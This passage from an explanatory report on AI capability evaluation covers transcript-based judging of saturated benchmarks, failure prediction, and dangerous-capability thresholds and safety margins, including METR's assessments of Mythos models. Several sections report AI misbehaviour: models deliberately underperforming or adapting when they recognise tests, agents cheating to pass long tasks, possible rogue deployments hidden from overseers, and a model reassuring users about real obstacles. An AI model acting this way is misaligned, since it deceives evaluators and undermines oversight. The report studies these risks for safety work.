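Removing the reasoning roughly tripled or quadrupled the error in every domain except maths, where the increase could be due to chance. In science, pairwise judging without the reasoning did worse than the baseline. Tool use made up about half of the text in coding and cybersecurity, but removing it made a difference only in cybersecurity. Removing the models' ordinary messages had no significant effect in any domain.

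The signal was also spread throughout the transcript. Cutting out the first, middle or last third usually made little difference, though in cybersecurity the last third mattered more than the others.

The dependence on written reasoning could become a problem. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that AI systems are losing several of the properties that let overseers monitor them, and *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. The method can work without visible reasoning, at least in coding. When the researchers tested it on six closed models with hidden reasoning, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six.

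### When a new kind of model appears

The researchers also ran the test on earlier models in maths and science, for a total of ten half-year periods from early 2024 to early 2026. Pairwise judging did no better than the baseline in four of them.

| Test period | Baseline error | Pairwise judging error |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, early 2024 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Science, late 2024 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Maths, early 2025 | 3.41 | 3.97 |
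| Maths, early 2026 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

In the first two rows the errors are equal, probably because the judges at the time couldn't tell better solutions from worse ones. The method ignores any benchmark on which the judge doesn't detect differences in ability. If no benchmarks are left, it returns the baseline, which is the references' average. In maths in early 2026, the error grew as the judge read more tasks, which is a sign of a consistent bias that more data can't average out.

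The most serious failure was in early 2025, when five of the eight targets were among the first reasoning models but the judge and the references were all older, non-reasoning models. The mean squared error was 0.24 for the three non-reasoning targets and 6.20 for the five reasoning models, whose abilities the method underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. If the method underestimates a model's ability by 2.5 units, it predicts a 50% pass rate on a task that the model passes 92% of the time.

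Hiding the reasoning from the judge cut the error to 3.37, but this was still far higher than for the ordinary models, so unfamiliar text was not the whole cause. The drop could also be chance. Perhaps the new models' solutions to easy problems looked only a little better than the old ones, while their ability on hard problems had jumped. A sensitivity calibrated on older models would then underestimate the gain in ability, because the judge preferred the new solutions only modestly.

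Predictions from transcript features were even worse, with a squared error of 578 in maths, or a typical miss of 24 units. The regression was probably fitted to short transcripts and then extrapolated to much longer ones.

An evaluator needs a method like this most when a new kind of model arrives. While progress is steady, extending the recent trend gives a fair guess at the next models' abilities. When the trend breaks, the transcripts are the only new information a saturated benchmark provides, but the calibration used to interpret them comes from before the break. The method's error check can't show whether that calibration still holds, because it only predicts one old model from the others. The error in 2025 also made the new models look weaker than they were, which is more dangerous than making them look stronger.

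Averaging three judges reduced the error in early 2025 from 3.97 to 2.75, which is still very large. Including reasoning models among the references fixed the problem, and by late 2025 the error in maths had fallen to 0.27. References also go out of date. For science models from early 2026, the error was 0.25 with references from the previous half-year and 10.39 with references from 2023. But someone has to measure the new references' abilities on tasks that aren't yet saturated, so the method can keep a benchmark useful while harder tests are being written but can't replace those tests.

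### Telling which run will fail

The judges in the saturation study never saw a failed run. On tasks that every model fails, a judge would have to recognise progress towards a solution that it probably couldn't find itself. Researchers have studied the simpler question of whether the transcript of an unfinished run reveals that the run will fail.

Published predictors of failure often have a reported AUROC of 0.85 to 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a predictor can score this well without reading the run. In the paper's example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor gives every run of the first task a 10% chance of failure and every run of the second a 90% chance. Pairing each of the ten failures with each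 of the ten successes gives 100 comparisons. The predictor gets 81 right and one wrong, and the other 18 are ties between runs of the same task. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.90. Among runs of the same task it is 0.5, no better than guessing.

In a large benchmark, nearly all pairs come from different tasks or different models. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that such pairs made up more than 99.93% of the total in their main datasets, so they calculated a within-task AUROC, as Hathidara did, and kept each model's runs separate. The table gives the results for about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama models.

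| What the predictor sees | Ordinary AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only how often the model fails the task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Short runs drop out of the later rows, which could distort the trend. But among runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

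Failures were harder to predict in stronger models. Across 17 models in another dataset, within-task AUROC fell as ability rose (a correlation of −0.66), from 0.832 for the weakest model to 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Each model had only about 60 usable pairs, so the individual figures are rough, but the other datasets show the same trend. After ten turns, AUROC was 0.636 for the smallest Llama model and 0.569 for the largest. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth. Weak agents may fail in obvious ways, such as repeating a command that doesn't work, while a strong agent's mistake can look like competent work.

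So success seems hardest to predict from the transcripts of the strongest models, which evaluators care about most. Weak predictors may partly explain this. Most relied on counts, word statistics or the agent's internal activations, and in the saturation study, simple features of this kind did much worse than a language model that compared two solutions.

The present signal is too weak, at least for saving money. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and found that stopping failing runs early would help only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93. Early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. Choosing the right tasks worked far better. With two million tokens, a policy that favoured tasks likely to be solved with few tokens solved 162 of them, compared with 53 for taking the tasks in turn.

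Within-task AUROC also needs at least one success and one failure on the same task, so, as with self-forecasts, it is undefined when every attempt fails.

### What a fail or a pass can hide

A failed run can still contain evidence of skill. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used language models to search 1,634 of the transcripts for particular behaviours. Agents that recovered from a failed tool call or a missed instruction were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, and agents that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed.

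An evaluator could count these behaviours even on tasks that every agent fails. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, agents almost never solved a whole problem, but those that wrote tests for their own code did better on the intermediate steps. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, call this hidden progress. These counts need the same caution as failure prediction, though. If errors are easier to recover from on easy tasks, recovery will correlate with success even if it doesn't cause success, so the fairest comparison is between runs of the same task.

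Transcripts can also show that a low score comes from faults in the test. In about 40% of the failed tasks that Kapoor and colleagues examined, the agent hit at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. In a benchmark where agents handle requests from airline customers, Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including answer keys that broke the airline's policy and errors in the database. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models. The models had therefore averaged only 1.6% on the faulty tasks, and those low scores gave no information about their abilities.

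Part of the increase could come from selection. The search began with tasks that agents almost never solved, and removing such tasks raises the score whether or not they are faulty. But people checked each task by hand, and a team at Amazon had independently flagged 20 of the same 25 tasks. Language models were less reliable on their own. GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones, so people still need to check the results.

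Solutions that pass can also differ in ways the scores don't show. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests, often because of code quality or style. On the airline tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when customers pressed for something the policy forbids.

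## Early warning of dangerous capabilities

AI developers use failed tests as evidence that a model can't yet do something dangerous. In its safety policy, a developer names a capability, such as designing a new biological weapon, and commits to extra safeguards for any model that has it. Testing such a capability directly would be dangerous or illegal, so evaluators use safer tasks that a model with the capability should be able to do. If a model fails them, the developer can argue that it lacks the capability. Once a model passes them all, the developer can no longer make that argument, and the score doesn't show how far the model's abilities extend beyond the tasks.

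### What a failed test rules out

A failure is reassuring only if a capable model would probably have passed. Let q be the probability, before the test, that a model has the dangerous capability, and r the probability that a model with the capability would fail anyway. If models without it always fail, the probability that the model has it after a failed test is

qr / (qr + 1 − q)

The table shows the result when q is 20%.

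| Test | Chance that a capable model fails (r) | Chance that the model is capable after failing |
|---|---|---|
| Well matched to the dangerous work | 5% | 1.2% |
| The same test, with a 30% chance that a capable model hides its ability | 33.5% | 7.7% |
| Much harder than the dangerous work | 90% | 18% |

A test that is much harder than the dangerous work takes a long time to saturate, but failing it is only weak evidence that a model is safe. A test slightly easier than the dangerous work is more useful, because models should pass it some time before they become dangerous. It will also set off some false alarms, and models will saturate it sooner.

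One such test is CoBench, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes. (The two are the same model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards.) CoBench gives a model a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from before engineers solved a problem, and asks it to find the cause. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, so it counts Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence that the model can't. This argument depends on Anthropic's estimate being right.

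### METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5

By the spring of 2026, METR's time-horizon suite was nearly saturated. The Decoder reported that METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

In June, METR (2026) tested the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to give a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR couldn't get an upper bound from these tasks and said it would need to develop more hard tasks.

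If Mythos 5 had attempted each of the 38 tasks once and failed them all, METR could have put its average success rate on such tasks below about 8% with 95% confidence. Without that upper bound, METR had to rely on other evidence. It judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results were consistent with the existing trend. A small amount of information from Anthropic also supported this judgment. But the results were also consistent with progress well above the trend, so the tasks alone couldn't establish whether Mythos 5 had this capability.

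The model's mistakes were more direct evidence. Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on a separate, open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success and which information to focus on. Mistakes like these could ruin a weeks-long project, but METR didn't say how often they happened. It said a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

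### Relying on the developer's evidence

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May, had already shown what METR could do with more access. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. It combined six benchmarks with eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure and working out how to mimic sunlight. It also considered the absence of things it would have expected to see if the models were more capable.

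METR concluded that AI agents at these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. This limit is consistent with the agents' weaker performance on tasks that required strategy, stealth or predicting an adversary. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

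In September, METR (2026) based its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on evidence from Anthropic and on what it knew about earlier models. Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a staff member. METR also gained confidence in its upper bound from a source it couldn't disclose. METR itself ran only three evaluations, over ten business days.

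Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than earlier Claude models on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR thought the model's training might have targeted similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level on two other evaluations, an open-ended research task called Sunlight and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

METR argued that feedback in real AI research is often sparser and more expensive than in tests, so researchers depend more on foresight and judgement. Since Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level in these skills, METR concluded, as it had in June, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

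Data from 212 benchmarks and from daily use can reveal more than 38 tasks can, but an outside evaluator can't easily check how the developer selected that data. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR (2026) said that a similar evaluation, of Claude Opus 5.5, was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it has complied.

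Greater access can also make an evaluator's conclusions harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

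### How much warning a test gives

If H is a model's current time horizon, L is the length of the tasks that would signal danger, and D is the doubling time, then

lead time = D × log₂(L / H)

Suppose the horizon is 16 hours and the danger begins when a model can do 256-hour tasks half the time. Such tasks take more than six 40-hour weeks, similar in length to the projects in METR's conclusions. The horizon must double four times to reach them. The lead time is about 14 months at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, or 28 months at METR's original figure of seven months.

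The table shows how other assumptions change the result. Every row after the second uses a doubling time of 3.6 months, except where progress speeds up.

| Assumption | Doublings left | Lead time in months |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling every 3.6 months | 4 | 14 |
| Steady doubling every 7 months | 4 | 28 |
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, starting at 3.6 months | 4 | 11 |
| The true horizon is already 55 hours | 2.2 | 8 |
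| A 20% success rate is enough to be dangerous | 2 | 7 |
| Better elicitation makes the horizon seven times as long | 1.2 | 4 |

The 55-hour figure is the top of METR's interval for Mythos Preview. The row for a 20% success rate uses the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which predicts that rate on tasks four times as long as the horizon. An attacker who can try many times may not need a 50% success rate.

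The last row uses the sevenfold gain that the AI Security Institute got on its cyber tasks by raising the token limit. An evaluator who tests with a low token limit can therefore lose most of the expected warning when someone else runs the model with a higher one.

Sudden jumps in capability are harder to plan for than steady progress. Mythos Preview improved on Anthropic's earlier models by more than the trend predicted, and OpenAI's models made a similar jump on the Zero Energy cyber range. Anthropic believes its own jump was a one-time event that raised the whole trend line. Even if that is right, a jump of two doublings would remove about seven months of warning at once.

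Evaluation and release also take time. METR made its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, and the summary came out with the model 47 days later, on November 9. That delay is more than 40% of the recent doubling time.

In an earlier assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried to put an upper bound on the capabilities OpenAI might reach over the next six months, based on past systems and the time-horizon trend. Horizons grow 1.8-fold in six months if they double every seven months, and 3.2-fold if they double every 3.6 months. At the faster rate, evaluations need much longer tasks to give the same six months of warning.

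### Thresholds and safety margins

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its accompanying compliance framework define several thresholds. The table gives Anthropic's decisions for Mythos 5.1. "CB" stands for chemical and biological weapons.

| Threshold | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1: can significantly help people with basic technical training to produce known weapons | Treated as reached | At least as capable overall as models already treated this way |
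| CB-2: can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons | Not reached | Weak ideas, judgement and calibration |
| AI research: can replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or AI progress accelerates dramatically | Not reached | Staff's daily experience, and no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI |
| Cyber tier 2: can carry out whole operations autonomously with new methods of attack | Not reached | No new methods of attack seen |
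| Harmful manipulation tier 2 | Inconclusive | The test appears saturated and uses simulated targets |

On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic had set in advance as notable. On a virology exam with images, it scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.22. These tests can no longer rule out CB-1 capabilities, so Anthropic assumes that the model has them and applies the matching safeguards. This cautious response to a saturated test doesn't require proof that the model is dangerous.

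Anthropic handled saturation differently in other areas. Recent models had beaten the best human results on many of its automated AI research tasks, so it didn't run those tasks on Mythos 5.1. It based its decision mostly on daily use and on measures of its overall progress. Anthropic had already said in August that it was less confident than before in its assessment of this risk, partly because its most concrete tests had saturated.

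Anthropic kept one biology test useful by adding new measures of performance. In the test, a model analyses RNA sequences, predicts how well new ones will work and designs its own. Anthropic used to report the overall quality of the predictions and the quality of the best design. It now also reports the quality of the predictions for the top 5% of sequences and of the median design, because it found that these measures separated recent models better. Mythos 5.1 performed above the 75th percentile of 57 human participants on the original measures. Anthropic calls the test an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient" for designing new biological sequences, so a high score doesn't by itself mean that a model has reached CB-2.

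Anthropic nevertheless gave Mythos 5.1 stronger biology safeguards than it gave weaker models, without deciding that it had reached CB-2. This works as a safety margin, though Anthropic doesn't say how large it is. In the cyber tests, partial results can show how close a model is to succeeding. ExploitBench, for example, tracks 16 steps towards exploiting a software flaw, from reaching the faulty code to running an attacker's own program.

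Other frameworks make the margin more explicit. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework sets alert thresholds meant to flag that a model may reach a critical capability before the next round of tests. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are expected to include a safety margin in their risk tiers to allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after testing.

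OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, although the company did not have definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

It is hard to judge how far a model is below a threshold that has no number. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached CB-2 but asks what score would have changed the decision. In one exercise, reviewers estimated that reproducing participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If each new model is only a little better than the last, a developer with no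 stated limit can keep concluding that the latest one is still safe.

### Meeting a threshold on a forecast

The "dramatic acceleration" part of the AI research threshold is hard to test because the evidence arrives late. In September, Anthropic wrote that its indicators lag and that it would have trouble measuring a very recent speed-up. One indicator is its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Mythos 5 scored 159.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 (interval 158.2 to 169.0). The interval is more than four times as wide as the gap between the two models, so the index can show only large changes in pace.

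METR's November assessment estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that AI probably caused most of the increase. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

This doesn't clearly contradict Anthropic's statement that it had seen no sustained doubling due to AI. If AI caused 60% of a doubling, AI alone would have raised the pace to only 1.6 times the old one. Mowshowitz nevertheless objects strongly to Anthropic's decision, made days after METR's estimate, that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold.

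On November 10, a day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration. Anthropic said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The purpose of an early warning is to let people act on a forecast instead of waiting for slow indicators. But a company could use an optimistic forecast to put off a decision, and outsiders can't check the forecast if the main evidence is confidential.

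### Tests of the wrong skill

A model that fails a test of one skill can still be dangerous because of another. AI companies train models heavily on tasks that a program can check, so high scores on such tasks may overstate what a model can do in open-ended work. METR (2026) concluded, mostly from speedrun results and information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research.

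METR has responded by adding tests of judgement, such as designing evaluations. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the change but said much more work was needed, according to Newsroom America.

Tests of judgement can also mislead, because a model that fails all of them could still make research much faster. Suppose judgement takes up a quarter of researchers' time and AI does everything else instantly. Research would then go four times as fast. A model's poor judgement is therefore evidence against full automation, but much weaker evidence against dramatic acceleration.

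METR (2026) made a similar criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, saying it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence.

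Automatic grading can also measure the wrong thing. Anthropic plans to drop a test in which models design DNA fragments that evade safety screening, because the grader may reject valid approaches and accept designs that wouldn't work. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, but because of these possible grading errors, neither a low score nor a high one is strong evidence about real danger.

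### Models that hold back

A model that recognises a test might deliberately fail it. In the earlier example, a 30% chance that a capable model would do this raised the probability that a failing model had the capability from 1.2% to 7.7%. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, because a model that deliberately fails one might deliberately fail them all.

Recent models often recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes its main figure from Anthropic's analysis of the internal activity of Mythos 5.2. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape one of the model's choices in 43% of transcripts from its behavioural audits, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

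These audits examine behaviour, not dangerous capabilities, and a model that notices a test may simply behave better. But cheema notes that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, noticing a test changes behaviour. The 43% therefore shows that models could adapt to tests, but not that they hide abilities.

Evaluators have several partial defences. Anthropic runs many of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. Even this version refused or did worse than it could on a small fraction of tasks. METR asks for access to the model's reasoning, where a plan to fail might appear. However, this check is less reliable for Mythos 5.1, which is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what its reasoning shows.

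Daily use is a useful check on test results because a model would have to hide its ability across thousands of ordinary jobs. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no deliberate underperformance. However, the model scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on CoBench, even though staff found it somewhat more useful for the kind of work CoBench tests. Anthropic suggests that it scored lower because it spent less time investigating each problem, which is plausible. Evaluators should look into such mismatches, since a model that held back only on tests would produce the same pattern.

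Some models cheat to pass evaluations. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR found that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. Counting these runs as passes overstates a model's capabilities. That error is safer than missing a real capability, but it can cause a false alarm.

### Help from models that fail

Showing that a model can't do a job alone doesn't show that it can't help someone else do it. Anthropic gave teams of biologists and AI specialists 16 hours with Mythos 5.1 to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant-disease specialists and three included general microbiologists.

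The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they couldn't have completed the task without the model. Anthropic reports no comparison team without AI, so the exercise can't show how much the model helped. The exercise still suggests that a model below the CB-2 threshold can make up for much of a team's missing expertise.

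Evaluators could measure this help with a controlled trial in which some people work with AI and others without. METR did so with experienced software developers in early 2025 and found that AI made them about 20% slower. When it began a larger study that August, many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) considers the new data unreliable and says these refusals probably make its estimate of how much AI speeds up developers too low.

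Surveys are easier to run but less trustworthy. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company estimated that it sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two. METR suspects that the staff estimates were too high. For weapons, Anthropic sets the CB-1 threshold at the level where a model significantly helps a person, well before it can replace an expert.

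### Process signals in published decisions

Developers and evaluators already use process signals in safety decisions, but mostly as qualitative descriptions. Anthropic cited poor technical calibration as one of the weaknesses that led it to decide Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. The model presented guesses as firm estimates and made plans that ignored limits on staff and laboratory space. It also reassured users about real obstacles until they challenged it. Experts identified these faults by working with the model, and Anthropic gave no Brier score or minimum standard for calibration.

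METR had noted similar weaknesses in Mythos Preview. An online summary of that evaluation, *METR*, reports that the model rediscovered four of five key insights on an unpublished machine-learning task, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. But Mythos Preview judged ideas poorly, didn't test its hypotheses enough and drew overconfident conclusions. Counting only the insights would have shown a large improvement but not the weaknesses that limited the model's research.

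Relying on such weaknesses is risky because they may be easy to fix, as GPT-6 Astra's failure to stop was in Peng and colleagues' factory tests. Anthropic says better prompts and tools partly correct Mythos 5.1's failures, although gaps in knowledge and original ideas remain even with persistent effort. It also suspects the weaknesses were worse in the helpful-only version its experts tested than in the released model. Before evaluators treat poor calibration as a reason to consider a model safe, they should try to correct it with prompts, tools and training, then test the model again.
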